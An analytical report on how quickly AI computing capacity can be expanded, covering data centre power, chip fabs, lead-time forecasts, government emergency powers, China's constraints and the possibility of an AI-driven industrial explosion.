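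In mid-2026 only about 2 GW of the planned 90 GW of on-site generation was running, at four American sites, and three-quarters of it belonged to xAI. Another 1.2% of the 90 GW was under construction, 36% had permits, and the rest had only been announced or was in early planning. Cleanview's *Data Center Developers Want to Build Their Own Power Plants* forecasts 3 GW by the end of 2026 and between 5 and 13 GW a year later. The 99 AI data centres that Epoch AI tracks, most of them American, have a total capacity of 20.4 GW, so roughly nine-tenths of large AI data centre capacity still depends on the grid.

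Many announced data centres open late, whatever their source of power. Of 110 projects due in 2025, 26% were late and another 10% quietly changed their dates, according to Semafor's *Data centers hit by power delays, equipment shortages* (2026). Sightline Climate (2026), a data firm, predicted that 30% to 50% of the capacity due worldwide in 2026 would not be ready by the end of the year. Of the roughly 16 GW due across some 140 projects, only 5 GW was under construction, and the other 11 GW had merely been announced.

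Knuhtsen and colleagues at SemiAnalysis dispute these figures. They say that the two largest cloud companies alone had more than 5 GW under construction, and that most of the delayed capacity was speculative and never likely to open in 2026. SemiAnalysis has an interest in the argument because it sells a rival forecast, but Sightline's numbers partly support SemiAnalysis's case. If half of the 16 GW opened on time, at least 3 GW would have to come from projects that showed no sign of construction in February. A data centre typically takes 12 to 18 months to build, so Sightline had probably missed some construction.

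SemiAnalysis's forecast of how much the largest cloud companies would build for themselves by the end of 2026 changed by only about 1% in six months. Delays therefore mainly affect newcomers without customers, equipment or permits. An established company, or a government that took one over, could expect to finish much closer to schedule.

### What the builder still has to wait for

On-site engines let a data centre open without waiting for grid studies, grid upgrades or large turbines. Suppose a data centre takes 18 months to build, its grid connection takes five years and its engines arrive within 12 months. It opens after 60 months if it waits for the grid and after 18 if it uses the engines. If the engines also need a gas pipeline that takes three years, it opens after 36 months, saving only two years.

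Epoch AI finds that data centres with their own generators almost always connect to the grid eventually. Meta's site in El Paso, Texas, will run on 813 small gas generators for its first five years and may then join the local grid. Once a site is connected, its generators can serve as backup.

Postponing the grid connection also protects a builder from sudden rule changes. In the summer of 2026, the governor of Texas halted new data centre connections while the state's grid operator audited hundreds of proposals, but a data centre with its own generators could still open. A builder can also postpone getting an air permit by using temporary turbines, but a court may later order the owner to stop using them.

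These methods work much better for one builder than for all builders at once. The first buyers of trailer-mounted turbines and fuel cells got them within months, but the factories that make them are small. Tens of gigawatts of new orders would create another queue, and as with large turbines, only a buyer with priority could skip it.

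## Adding the delays together

A builder that puts generators beside a data centre does not have to wait for a grid connection, but still needs land, halls, chips and the generators themselves. Steps done in sequence add up, while steps done in parallel take only as long as the longest one, so the opening date depends on the critical path, which is the longest chain of steps that must follow one another. Every other step has some slack, the time it can run late without delaying the opening.

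### One gigawatt, with chips already in production

Suppose a company decides to build a data centre that draws 1 GW in total. Epoch AI puts the typical cost at about $30 billion. With the mix of chips in Colossus 2, the site would hold roughly 900,000 H100-equivalents. Chips are not scarce on this scale. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, Broadcom shipped 2 million H100-equivalents of Google's TPU chips in the third quarter of 2026, so the site would need the equivalent of about six weeks of those shipments.

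| Step | Duration | Earliest start | Finish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land and permits | 6 months | Month 0 | Month 6 |
| Halls | 18 months | Month 6 | Month 24 |
| On-site generators | 15 months | Month 6 | Month 21 |
| Chips, from order to delivery | 6 months | Any time up to month 18 | Month 24 |
| Installation | 3 months | Month 24 | Month 27 |

The critical path is land (6 months), then the halls (18 months), then installation (3 months), for a total of 27 months. The generators have three months of slack. Finishing the halls in 12 months instead of 18 would open the site only three months sooner, because installation would then have to wait for the generators.

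The six months for land and permits is an optimistic assumption, since some developers spend years on preparation. The 15 months for generators is based on the average pace at which xAI added turbines around Memphis. Installation may now take less than three months. CoreWeave, a cloud company, gave that figure in May 2025 but had cut it to weeks by the end of the year, according to Epoch AI.

Changing one step can change the critical path. If the builder relies on a grid connection that takes five years, the site opens after 63 months, three years after the halls are finished. If the generators need a gas pipeline that takes three years, the site opens after 39 months. If the builder already has the land and permits, the site opens after 21 months, well inside the range of one to 3.6 years that Epoch AI found between the start of construction and the first gigawatt.

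### Ten gigawatts from new fabs

A project ten times as large would cost about $300 billion and need nine million H100-equivalents. Suppose other customers have booked every existing production line, so the buyer must pay for new fabs that can make that many in a year at full output.

In the middle of TSMC's range, a fab takes 30 months to build and 18 months to ramp up. If output rises in a straight line during the ramp, the fabs produce nine months' worth of full output by the end of it, or three-quarters of the order. The rest takes another three months. Installation takes three more, so the last chips start running in month 54, four and a half years after the decision. The first gigawatt could be running around month 40. The project finishes in month 45 at the fast end of TSMC's range and in month 63 at the slow end.

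Ordering twice as many fabs would save only about six months, because no fab produces anything before month 30.

The halls have plenty of slack here because crews can build ten 1 GW sites at once, but power may not. A buyer with priority for large gas turbines would have electricity in about 42 months, before most of the chips arrived. A buyer at the back of GE Vernova's queue would wait about 78 months, which would bring the whole project to 81 months. The fabs would then finish more than two years before their chips had any power.

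### The installed base and the pipeline

Both schedules start with a decision that adds no capacity until the lead time has passed. Meanwhile, capacity still grows because of decisions other people made years earlier.

The world was running roughly 40 million H100-equivalents at the start of December 2026. The 99 sites that Epoch AI tracks have 15.7 GW of computing equipment, and it estimates that they hold 46% of the world's AI computing capacity. If the ratio of chips to power worldwide is the same as in the five largest sites, the world total is about 37 million. The 46% share could be as low as 30% or as high as 79%, so the total could be between about 22 and 57 million.

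Chip sales lead to a similar estimate. Chipmakers sold about four million H100-equivalents in the last quarter of 2025, and Epoch AI finds that quarterly sales have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. On that trend they would sell about ten million in the last quarter of 2026, bringing the total sold to 49 million. If installation takes three months, about 39 million of those would be running. The two results are not independent, because Epoch AI uses its sales figures to work out what share of the world total its sites cover.

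The stock is growing more slowly than before. By Epoch AI's count in early 2026, it had grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, and it grew 2.6-fold in the year to November. Most of the slowdown comes from slower growth in yearly additions, which fell from about sixfold in 2023, when Nvidia's H100 went on sale in volume, to 2.5-fold. When additions grow at a steady rate, the stock's growth settles towards that same rate. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown but says they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation, Rubin.

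Growth of 2.5-fold a year would bring the running stock to about 100 million by the end of 2027. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to a 2025 scenario about rapid AI progress, projected the same number for December 2027. Its growth rate of 2.25-fold a year from March 2025 implies 41 million for December 2026, so it has been fairly accurate so far.

Much of the growth to 2028 can already be seen at data centre sites. In June 2026, Epoch AI published a list of data centres with the capacity it expected at each and when. The final entries add up to about 29 million H100-equivalents by April 2028, compared with 5.2 million running at those sites in March 2026, which was about 26% of the world's stock. If the rest of the stock grew at the same rate, the world would have about 110 million by April 2028. That is probably too high, because the list favours the largest projects.

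The list leaves out sites where construction has not begun, so it covers only the next two or three years. Beyond that, the pipeline consists of orders for fabs, lithography machines and turbines, and nobody can yet tell whose data centres they will supply.

Epoch AI's forecasts were less reliable for individual sites than for their total. The five largest sites in late November had 4.9 million H100-equivalents between them, and in June Epoch AI had forecast about 4.7 million for those sites. Colossus 2 was about a third ahead of its forecast, and Meta's Prometheus was nearly a quarter behind. A data centre in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, was due to reach 990,000 by mid-November, but it was not among the five largest, the smallest of which had 769,000.

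Some of the pipeline also depends on customers who have not yet secured the money. The Stack's *Broadcom's revenue booms, but AI labs need help buying custom chips* reports that six customers accounted for most of a 221% rise in Broadcom's AI chip revenue, and that the financing of its biggest deals is unclear. But Epoch AI concluded in an August 2026 case study of Anthropic that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle. A shortage of money would slow companies that sell AI services much more than it would slow a government, which can draw on public funds.

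The pipeline helps companies that already have a place in it. OpenAI had 1.9 GW at the end of 2025 and expects to reach the "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027. If that means 12 GW, it would add about 10 GW in two years, less than half the time the new-fab project takes. This is possible because chipmakers, cloud companies and turbine makers began preparing long before. A newcomer's gigawatt would be a little over 2% of the world's stock if it opened today, but probably well under 1% by the time it was ready.

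At a world output of ten million H100-equivalents a quarter, the ten-gigawatt project's entire chip order would take less than three months to produce. A government with first claim on that output would not need new fabs, but it would have to wait for data halls and power. That wait would be about 27 months if it could find enough small generators and about 45 months if it had to use large turbines.

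### Epoch AI's table of lead times

Epoch AI's 2025 essay on lead times estimated the main constraint and the resulting delay for each size of investment by an AI company.

| Investment in computing | Main constraint | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Under $30 million | Renting chips | About 0 |
| $30 million to $1 billion | Buying chips | About 0.5 years |
| $3 billion | Building a data centre | 1–2 years |
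| $10 billion to $30 billion | Building a very large data centre or power plant | 2–3 years |
| $30 billion | Upgrading a fab | 2 years |
| $300 billion | Building a new cutting-edge fab | 4–5 years |

The rule that each tenfold increase adds about a year fits this table. A straight line through the six rows, each placed at the middle of its range, rises by 1.0 year per tenfold increase. But the slope depends heavily on the last row, the new fab, and falls to about 0.8 years without it. The essay is also inconsistent, giving a main estimate of a year per tenfold increase but saying near the end that the true figure might be four months "instead of 8 months."

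The last row is also out of date. The essay estimated that $300 billion of computing would take tens or hundreds of millions of chips, while TSMC had made only one to two million H100s in 2024. By late 2026 the world's chipmakers were selling as much computing capacity as those H100s provided every couple of weeks. Spending on AI chips and data centres was approaching $1 trillion a year, so one buyer with $300 billion could in principle outbid others for existing output. As the industry grows, a project has to be larger before it needs its own fabs.

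### How one year becomes five

The essay started with OpenAI's computing equipment, which was worth more than $15 billion in mid-2025 and growing about 2.2-fold a year. At that pace, it would be worth a trillion dollars around 2030. The essay forecast that longer lead times would delay this to around 2035.

Going from $15 billion to $1 trillion is a 67-fold increase, or 1.8 tenfold steps. If each tenfold step adds a year, the delay should be 1.8 years, which would move the date to 2032. The essay gets five years by letting the delays accumulate. Each yearly step is a 2.2-fold increase, about a third of a tenfold step, so its lead time is about a third of a year longer than the last one's. If each step can begin only when the one before has finished, the extra waits add up.

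| Step | Value of computing reached | Date on trend | Delay counted once | Delays accumulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $33 billion | Mid-2026 | 0.3 years | 0.3 years |
| 2 | $73 billion | Mid-2027 | 0.7 years | 1.0 years |
| 3 | $160 billion | Mid-2028 | 1.0 years | 2.1 years |
| 4 | $351 billion | Mid-2029 | 1.4 years | 3.4 years |
| 5 | $773 billion | Mid-2030 | 1.7 years | 5.1 years |

With the four-month figure, the accumulated delay would be only 1.7 years, so more than three years of the five-year slip come from the assumption that companies expand strictly in sequence. That assumption depends on investors waiting for returns, not on construction speed.

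If companies order the next expansion while they are still building the last, the delay counts only once. If they also anticipate the longer lead time and order earlier, there may be no delay at all. Long lead times delay people who change their plans suddenly much more than people who planned ahead.

The essay acknowledged that investors might not wait. Its forecast covered only a company's total stock of computing power. The essay predicted that laboratories could keep enlarging their training runs fivefold a year for another year or two by giving training a larger share of that stock.

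### Growth since the forecast

Investors have not waited so far. OpenAI committed to spending about $50 billion on computing in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget, according to Epoch AI. At the essay's growth rate, it would have spent about $35 billion. Anthropic's spending was growing fourfold a year and had reached nearly $10 billion a quarter. If OpenAI does reach 12 GW by the end of 2027 and keeps growing at the implied rate, it will have a trillion dollars' worth of data centres in 2029, a year earlier than on the trend that the essay expected lead times to slow.

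The largest data centres have also kept growing. Epoch AI finds that the record for computing capacity at a single site has grown about 3.3-fold a year since August 2024, doubling every seven months. This estimate rests on only ten data points from five sites, and Epoch AI got rates from 2.3- to 5.1-fold a year when it varied the data to allow for errors. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), which covers an earlier period and counts somewhat different things, found that the performance of the leading machines doubled every nine months up to early 2025. Neither series shows a slowdown.

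Part of this growth comes from better chips, which do not need bigger buildings, so power is a better measure of construction. The record for a single site's power has doubled every ten months, or grown 2.3-fold a year. At that rate, the largest site's power grows tenfold in under three years.

The timeline for one of the essay's examples, Meta's Hyperion data centre in Louisiana, has moved in the same direction. The essay gave it a lead time of four to five years, with completion in late 2029 or 2030. Epoch AI now expects Hyperion to open in January 2028, about three years after work began, with 3.7 million H100-equivalents, though Meta may still be adding buildings after that.

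Companies did not pause between expansions, partly because customers were already paying, so investors could see returns on the last data centre before the next one was half built. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that demand for AI output appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to supply it. The hourly price of renting a chip rose about 30% in the first months of 2026.

The forecast could still prove right later. Epoch AI expects no data centre to be much larger than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027, a gap of more than a year, before Cedar Rapids and Hyperion bring the record back to its trend. Money may also limit growth before construction does. Epoch AI calculated in June 2026 that the five largest cloud companies were about to spend more on construction and equipment than their businesses bring in. You thinks that once the leading laboratories have absorbed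 most of the world's chips, keeping up their fourfold growth would mean more than doubling investment every year, which is feasible only if AI greatly speeds up the economy. Such a slowdown would come from the price of computing, which a ruler willing to squeeze the rest of the economy could ignore for some time.

### The buffer for each size of expansion

We can now compare the delays for different amounts of capacity an actor might want to add, counting from the decision until the capacity is running.

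| Expansion | Newcomer | Builder with a prepared site or first claim on supplies | What sets the date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to tens of thousands of chips | About 6 months to buy | Days to rent | Delivery of chips |
| 100,000 to 300,000 chips | 1–2 years | 4 months or more | The building |
| 1 GW | 27 months, or 63 with a five-year grid connection | 21 months | The halls, or the grid |
| 10 GW | 54–81 months | 27–45 months | Fabs or turbines for a newcomer, halls or turbines for a builder with first claim |
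| More than existing fabs can supply | 45–81 months | 45–63 months | New fabs, or turbines |

The four-month figure is how long xAI took to build the first phase of Colossus in an empty factory. The last row is the only one where a builder with first claim on everything waits about as long as a newcomer, and even there the existing fabs keep delivering while new ones are built. For smaller projects, the wait depends far more on who is building than on how much they build. A four-year buffer for a newcomer with $300 billion may shrink to a little over two years for a government that can take over other buyers' orders.

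All these figures are for capacity that nobody has begun to build. An actor who took control of the sites on Epoch AI's list could have about 29 million H100-equivalents by April 2028, sixteen months from now, without ordering any new chip fabs or power plants.

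## How fast a government can build by command

Construction took only about three of the almost 13 years spent on the Cardinal–Hickory Creek power line, and other lead times divide similarly. Part of each is physical, because concrete takes weeks to harden and a wafer takes months to pass through a fab. The rest comes from permits, courts, queues and owners who won't spend money until they are fairly sure of a return. A determined government can waive a permit, go to the head of a queue or pay for equipment it may never use, so only the physical part could set a firm minimum.

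### Crash programmes

In April 1941 Ford broke ground near Detroit on Willow Run, a B-24 bomber factory that cost the US government roughly $100 million. The first bomber left the line about 17 months later, in September 1942, but Ford finished only a few dozen by the end of that year. It had cut expensive steel dies for a design that the Army kept changing, and many workers, who had to live in trailers and huts, soon quit. Output peaked at 428 bombers in August 1944, more than three years after construction began. Washington had stopped civilian car production in February 1942 to free factories and steel for the war.

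A fab also goes up quickly but ramps up production slowly, and its faults are harder to spot than a badly fitted wing.

The synthetic rubber programme went more smoothly. Japan's conquests in early 1942 cut the United States off from about 90% of its natural rubber. The government spent about $700 million on some 50 plants, and output of the main synthetic type rose from under 4,000 tons in 1942 to about 670,000 in 1944. German chemists had worked out the recipe more than a decade earlier and American companies had already made small amounts, so engineers mostly had to scale up a known process. The new plants competed for valves and heat exchangers with makers of aviation fuel and escort ships. The government also rationed petrol nationwide, mainly to save tyres. Building gas plants or data centres today is similar, because builders also use proven designs and are short mainly of parts.

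The Manhattan Project, which made the first atomic bombs for about $2 billion, had to invent its production processes while building the factories. At Oak Ridge in Tennessee, the Army evicted about 3,000 people, giving some of them only weeks to leave. Copper was scarce, so the Army borrowed about 14,000 tons of silver from the Treasury to wind the magnets of one plant.

Another Oak Ridge plant, K-25, cost about $500 million. It enriched uranium by pushing a gas through thousands of barriers with microscopic holes. Work began in mid-1943, and the plant's own 238-megawatt power station was running by the spring of 1944. But nobody could yet make a satisfactory barrier. In January 1944 General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, chose a new type and had the factory meant for the old one stripped and re-equipped. The first sections of K-25 started up in early 1945, but the whole plant was not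 running until that August. K-25 is the closest of these cases to a new leading-edge fab, because the power and the building were ready on time but the process was not.

The project also built a reactor at Hanford, in Washington State, in little more than a year, while Vogtle's first new reactor took ten years. The Hanford reactor made plutonium but no electricity, had no containment building, and returned its cooling water to the Columbia River. Cleaning up the site will cost hundreds of billions of dollars.

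In a more recent case, the German government announced on 27 February 2022, three days after Russia invaded Ukraine, that it would build terminals for liquefied natural gas. Crews drove the first pile at Wilhelmshaven in May, and the terminal opened on 17 December. Parliament had passed a law exempting such terminals from environmental impact assessment and shortening the time for objections. During 2022 the government's budget for its floating terminals rose from about €3 billion to over €6.5 billion.

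The Wilhelmshaven terminal is a chartered ship that was already four years old, so crews only had to build a jetty and a 26-kilometre pipeline. xAI also saved time this way, by using trailer-mounted turbines. A government could not charter a leading-edge fab, because the few that exist are full and nobody can move them.

These cases probably overstate how well governments build by command, because successes are easier to remember than failures. The US Army also built Canol, an oil pipeline and refinery in north-western Canada, for about $134 million between 1942 and 1944. It closed the system about a year after finishing it, because the oil was not worth the cost.

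### What an American president can order

An American president has considerable power to hurry construction, but less than in the 1940s. The main law is the Defense Production Act of 1950. It originally let the government requisition property and set prices and wages, but Congress let those powers expire in 1953, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog. In April 1952 President Harry Truman seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike, without relying on a specific statute. The Supreme Court ruled against him less than two months later.

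The Act still lets the government make a company accept its orders and fill them first, if the president judges that national defence requires it. It also allows loans, purchases and subsidies to expand production (Congressional Research Service, *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026*, 2026).

The Pentagon puts a priority clause in nearly all eligible contracts. The Conference Board's *Reauthorization of Defense Production Act* lists the B-2 bomber and the MRAP, a mine-resistant truck for the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, among the projects the act has helped. Manufacturers went from making fewer than 100 MRAPs a month in mid-2007 to more than 1,000 that December, partly because they got armour steel ahead of other buyers. Giving some orders priority delays others. In late 2020 a contract manufacturer had to put Covid vaccines ahead of Tepezza, a drug for a rare eye disease, and patients went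 without the drug for several months.

The Act counts energy as a strategic material (Congressional Research Service, 2025), so priority orders can cover power equipment. A priority order would move a buyer up the queue for gas turbines, but increasing the supply takes bigger factories or more manufacturers. The shortage has already brought the Italian maker Ansaldo Energia back to the American market (Patel, 2026, *Ansaldo Returns to U.S. Gas Turbine Market*).

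Priority orders also do not reach factories abroad. Washington could direct GE Vernova's turbine factory in South Carolina and TSMC's fabs in Arizona, but not TSMC's fabs in Taiwan or ASML's plant in the Netherlands. It could still get much of Taiwan's chip output by ordering Nvidia, an American company, to supply the government first.

In September 2026 President Donald Trump let the interior, commerce and energy secretaries each use the Defense Production Act's priority powers independently, though the order named no project, according to FingerLakes1.com's *Trump shifts Defense Production Act energy authority to Interior and Energy departments* (2026). On energy, the administration has mostly used the Act to hand out money. Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) describes a $1 billion fund that Congress created in 2025, of which the Energy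 Department has set aside up to $425 million for 13 coal plants. Boudreau's *DOE turns to defense funds to squeeze more from power grid* (2026) reports that some of the spending replaces a grid grant programme that is running out.

One award, of up to $50 million, will help add 290 megawatts of transmission capacity in Virginia and West Virginia, but the work will still take two years. Another $42 million will go to the Constitution Pipeline, which is to carry gas 125 miles from Pennsylvania to New York. Federal regulators first approved the pipeline in 2014, but New York refused it a water permit in 2016, and a subsidy can't override such a refusal.

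Most of the Act's powers were due to expire on 30 September 2026, though the Energy Department was still announcing awards under it in October. Congress has renewed it at least 53 times but let it lapse for several weeks in late 2025. A bill that a House committee approved 41–0 in April 2026 would allow priority orders only in a declared emergency. That would be a weak limit, because presidents declare emergencies readily. Trump declared one over the electricity grid in August (White House, *Declaring a National Emergency to Secure the United States Bulk-Power System*, 2026).

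Emergency powers can also slow construction. Trump's order restricts imports of grid equipment. Lawyers told Law360 that complying with it could make power projects slower and more expensive to build (*Trump Foreign Equipment Order Perplexes Power Cos*).

The Federal Power Act of 1935 works much faster because it applies to equipment that already exists. In an emergency, the energy secretary can order a power plant to run or a utility to make a temporary connection. In May 2025, Energy Secretary Chris Wright ordered the J.H. Campbell coal plant in Michigan to stay open days before its planned closure, and he later renewed the order. This immediately kept about 1.4 GW available, as much as a new gas plant would add after several years. Keeping the plant open had cost its owner about $80 million by September 2025. In October 2026, another emergency order let a power distributor tell large customers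 to switch to back-up supplies (Combs 2026, *Emergency order by US to 'prevent blackouts' could affect data centres*). Neither order added new capacity, but in a shortage a government can get a gigawatt for its own use by taking it from other users.

Building on federal land removes the need to buy a site and, in many cases, to get local zoning approval. In July 2025 the Energy Department chose four of its sites for AI data centres, including Oak Ridge. It hoped the first data centre would be operating by the end of 2027, more than two and a half years after it first asked companies for ideas. The companies still have to get chips, turbines and a grid connection.

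The same month, Trump signed an executive order directing agencies to shorten federal reviews for data centres that add more than 100 megawatts of demand. In 2026 the Army Corps of Engineers also added data centres to a standing permit for building on small areas of wetland. These measures save months or years for a project on federal land or in a wetland, but they save little time for one on private farmland that needs no federal review. States issue most air permits, and private groups can still sue, as the NAACP did over xAI's turbines.

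### China's power and China's chips

China shows what a state can build when it always has such authority. It added about 430 GW of generating capacity in 2024 and about 540 GW in 2025, while the United States added around 50 GW a year. Wind and solar made up about four-fifths of China's 2025 additions. Even at an average of a sixth of their rated output, they would supply about 70 GW, more than three times the total capacity of the 99 AI data centres that Epoch AI tracks. China also opened nearly 80 GW of coal plants in 2025, which can run through the night.

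China also builds power lines quickly. The Baihetan–Jiangsu line runs more than 2,000 kilometres from a dam in the south-west to the east coast and can carry 8 GW. Construction began in December 2020, and the line opened in July 2022. Cardinal–Hickory Creek is less than a tenth as long and took about twice as long to build. Counting from 2018, when China's energy regulator put the line on its priority list, the Chinese project took four years, less than a third of Cardinal–Hickory Creek's total including planning. One state-owned company builds and runs most of China's long-distance lines, with crews working on many sections at once. Local governments can take farmland if they pay compensation, and the owners have little chance of stopping them in court. The dam at the line's western end displaced about 100,000 people.

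Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in the Rhodium Group study *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*, put China ahead in energy but rate the rich democracies as dominant in semiconductors. A data centre needs both. Huawei, China's biggest developer of AI chips, has built one of the country's largest AI data centres at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, found that villages had been demolished to make room for it. Using satellite images, they estimate that it has about 81,000 H100-equivalents in operation, with a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000. SpaceX's Colossus 2 has about 14 times as many as the central estimate, and about eight times as many as the top of the range.

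Horinger was not built especially quickly. According to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026), crews began clearing land in October 2023, and the first building was running 20 months later. By August 2026, after 34 months, three buildings were together drawing 170 megawatts. Epoch AI expects a fourth to open in December 2026 and the next only in early 2028, which would bring the site to 141,000 H100-equivalents.

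Chips probably explain more of the gap than electricity does. Colossus 2 has about seven times Horinger's power but 14 times its computing capacity, so Huawei's chips do roughly half as much work per watt. Epoch AI also assumes, from a reported figure for the district, that about a quarter of Horinger's rack space is empty. The chips are scarce too. By the end of March 2026 Huawei had sold about 907,000 Ascend 910Cs, each with 0.76 times the computing capacity of an H100. Together they would equal about 690,000 H100s, about 60% of Colossus 2's capacity.

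The shortage begins with lithography. The Netherlands has never allowed ASML to ship an EUV machine to China, so SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, prints its finest patterns with older machines in several overlapping passes. Each pass takes machine time and risks misalignment, which raises costs and reduces the number of working chips. In a separate report on Huawei's plans, Epoch AI puts SMIC's best mass-production process at 113 million transistors per square millimetre, about half the density of TSMC's 3-nanometre process. Epoch AI expects the gap to last until at least 2030.

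In December 2025 Reuters reported that a secret Chinese state programme, which some of those involved compared to the Manhattan Project, had built a prototype EUV machine in Shenzhen. The machine could produce EUV light but had not yet made a working chip. The government wanted chips from it by 2028, but people close to the work thought 2030 was more realistic. Epoch AI thinks production machines are unlikely until after 2030. Like K-25's barrier, the machine poses problems that more workers and money alone can't solve.

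Memory is a tighter limit for now. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make about 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, but only 240,000 will use high-bandwidth memory made in China. Half of the total will use slower memory, and the rest will rely on foreign memory that was stockpiled or smuggled. The stockpile will probably run out this year. Together, Huawei's chips will have the computing power of about 880,000 Nvidia H100s, compared with about 23 million for Nvidia's chips.

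Huawei's newest chip has less raw computing power than the one before, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*. Epoch AI attributes this to a change in manufacturer. TSMC had made many of the older chip's processors, and Huawei shrank the new ones so that SMIC could make enough without defects.

Huawei has put off selling its AI chips abroad because demand in China exceeds supply (Shilov, 2026, *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*). The AI company DeepSeek reportedly plans to install at least 160,000 of the new Ascend 950DT chips in Inner Mongolia (TechNode, 2026, *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia*). That is at least half of the 320,000 that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make this year. The 160,000 chips would equal about 80,000 H100s, roughly the same computing power as Horinger.

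These limits keep China behind Nvidia's customers, but its output could still grow a great deal. In Epoch AI's optimistic case, China expands its high-bandwidth memory production 18-fold by the end of 2030, and Huawei makes 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents that year. The world had about 20 million at the end of 2025.

### What command takes off each lead time

How much time a government can save by command depends on how much of the delay is physical. For a fab in the United States, design and permits take 14 months, construction 24, tool installation and qualification at least 14, and the production ramp 12 to 24, for a total of 64 to 76 months. A government could save 25 months by choosing a prepared site, which would skip design and permits, and by putting enough workers on round-the-clock shifts to cut construction to Taiwan's 13 months. It could do little to shorten tool installation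 and qualification or the ramp.

| Project | Ordinary time | With full state authority | Time removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-voltage line (Cardinal–Hickory Creek) | 153 months | About 36 months | About three-quarters |
| Solar farm with batteries (Gemini) | About 72 months | About 24 months | Two-thirds |
| Large gas plant, from the back of the turbine queue | 78 months | 36–42 months | About half |
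| Leading-edge fab in the United States, to full output | 64–76 months | 39–51 months | A third or a little more |

The fab figures assume that the builder can buy EUV machines and already has a working process. Without them, a government can't confidently predict when a leading-edge fab would be ready.

Command therefore helps most in a country that already has chips but lacks electricity. *The Rise of “Watt’s Law”*, by Maryam Cope for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, argues that the United States is in that position and should treat AI computing as an emergency infrastructure need. China already has the electricity, so its government has much less to gain from building faster. If the American government overrode states, courts and other power customers, it could supply new chips from solar farms in about two years, or within days by taking electricity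 from existing users.

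## Whether AI and robots could shorten construction

Even with full state authority, a leading-edge fab in the United States would take about 39 to 51 months to reach full output, and most of that time goes to physical work. A ruler with much stronger AI might hope to shorten this work too, by letting AI manage it or building robots to do it.

### What AI speeds up today

So far, software has saved the most time on calculations. Pearl Street Technologies' SUGAR program automates grid connection studies. MISO, the Midwest's grid operator, tried it on a study that had taken engineers nearly two years. The program largely reproduced their results in ten days, according to an August 2025 letter from David Rosner of FERC to grid operators. SUGAR relies mainly on conventional automation, but PJM is working with Google on AI tools for its studies.

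Software that did PJM's main grid-connection studies overnight would save about 15 of the 60 months or more that a plant typically waits. The utility would still need transformers and crews to connect the plant.

In chipmaking, some of the largest gains are in preparing masks, the stencils for lithography. Light blurs at such small scales, so computers must calculate a distorted pattern that will print correctly. Nvidia reported in 2024 that its cuLitho software made this calculation 40 to 60 times faster for TSMC, and that generative AI doubled the speed again. Processing the wafers still takes about three months.

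An engineer who builds AI systems for a Samsung fab in the United States writes in *Why AGI May Not Significantly Accelerate Chip Manufacturing* that AI helps trace the causes of defects, which can prevent large losses of wafers. Robots would help less, because machines already do nearly everything in a leading-edge fab except maintenance and repairs.

Robots do better at simple, repeated tasks. In November 2025 the robot maker Figure reported that its humanoids had loaded more than 90,000 metal parts at a BMW plant in about 1,250 hours, about one every 50 seconds. The power company AES said in 2024 that its Maximo robot could install solar panels in half the usual time. Both figures come from companies promoting their own robots, and neither robot can build a power plant or a car factory. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity*, which follows 12 economic indicators,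 finds no decisive evidence yet of explosive growth.

### The industrial explosion

Stronger AI might do far more to shorten construction. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a self-described rough research note by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, describes a feedback loop in which robots and automated factories build more robots and factories. This industrial explosion would begin after AI had taken over most cognitive work, and Davidson and Hadshar divide it into three stages.

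In the first stage, AI directs human workers. Cameras and microphones on a worker's phone could let AI watch the job and give advice in real time, while other AI systems plan whole factories and coordinate projects. Davidson and Hadshar think this could raise physical output about tenfold within a few years. They multiply three rough factors:

| Source of extra output | Increase | Basis |
|---|---|---|
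| More productive workers | About 2× | The best workers in a firm produce 1.5 to 2 times the average |
| Better-run organisations | About 3× | Top firms are about three times as productive as the average |
| More manual workers | About 2× | People whose office jobs AI has taken switch to manual work |

The product is 12, which they round to 10. The factors probably overlap, since top firms presumably employ many of the best workers. The threefold gain from better-run organisations also looks high. Damon Binder, a researcher at the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, estimates in *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3 Going Faster* that the most productive tenth of plants produce at least about 50% more per unit of input than the average. He expects AI to close only about a third of that gap, a gain of about 12%. Using 1.12 instead of 3 would cut the product from 12 to about 4.5.

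More output also doesn't necessarily shorten each project proportionately. AI could give American fab builders some of the know-how that makes Taiwanese crews faster, and former office workers could fill extra shifts. Matching Taiwanese speed would save the Americans 11 months per fab, which is useful but much less than a tenfold speed-up.

In the second stage, robots replace the human workers, and factories can then make everything needed to build more factories. Davidson and Hadshar estimate in two ways how long the stock of robots and factories would take to double. One uses figures for American manufacturers, which added about $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 using $5.4 trillion of buildings and equipment. At that rate, they would need about two years to add as much value as their buildings and equipment are worth. Superhuman management might cut that to between six months and a year.

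The other estimate starts with a robot that costs $100,000. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot running around the clock would work three times as many hours and, if AI directs it with the skill of the best workers, do twice as much per hour. It would produce $240,000 of value a year and pay for itself in five months. Davidson and Hadshar lengthen this payback time to one or two years because rapid growth would require new factories, and building them quickly costs more. They then halve the longer figure, assuming AI removes the cost of human planning and design.

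Both methods give a doubling time of about a year or less. The note's estimate for the real world, which is less firm, is that initial doublings will take "a few years". The most recent doubling of the world's robots took six years.

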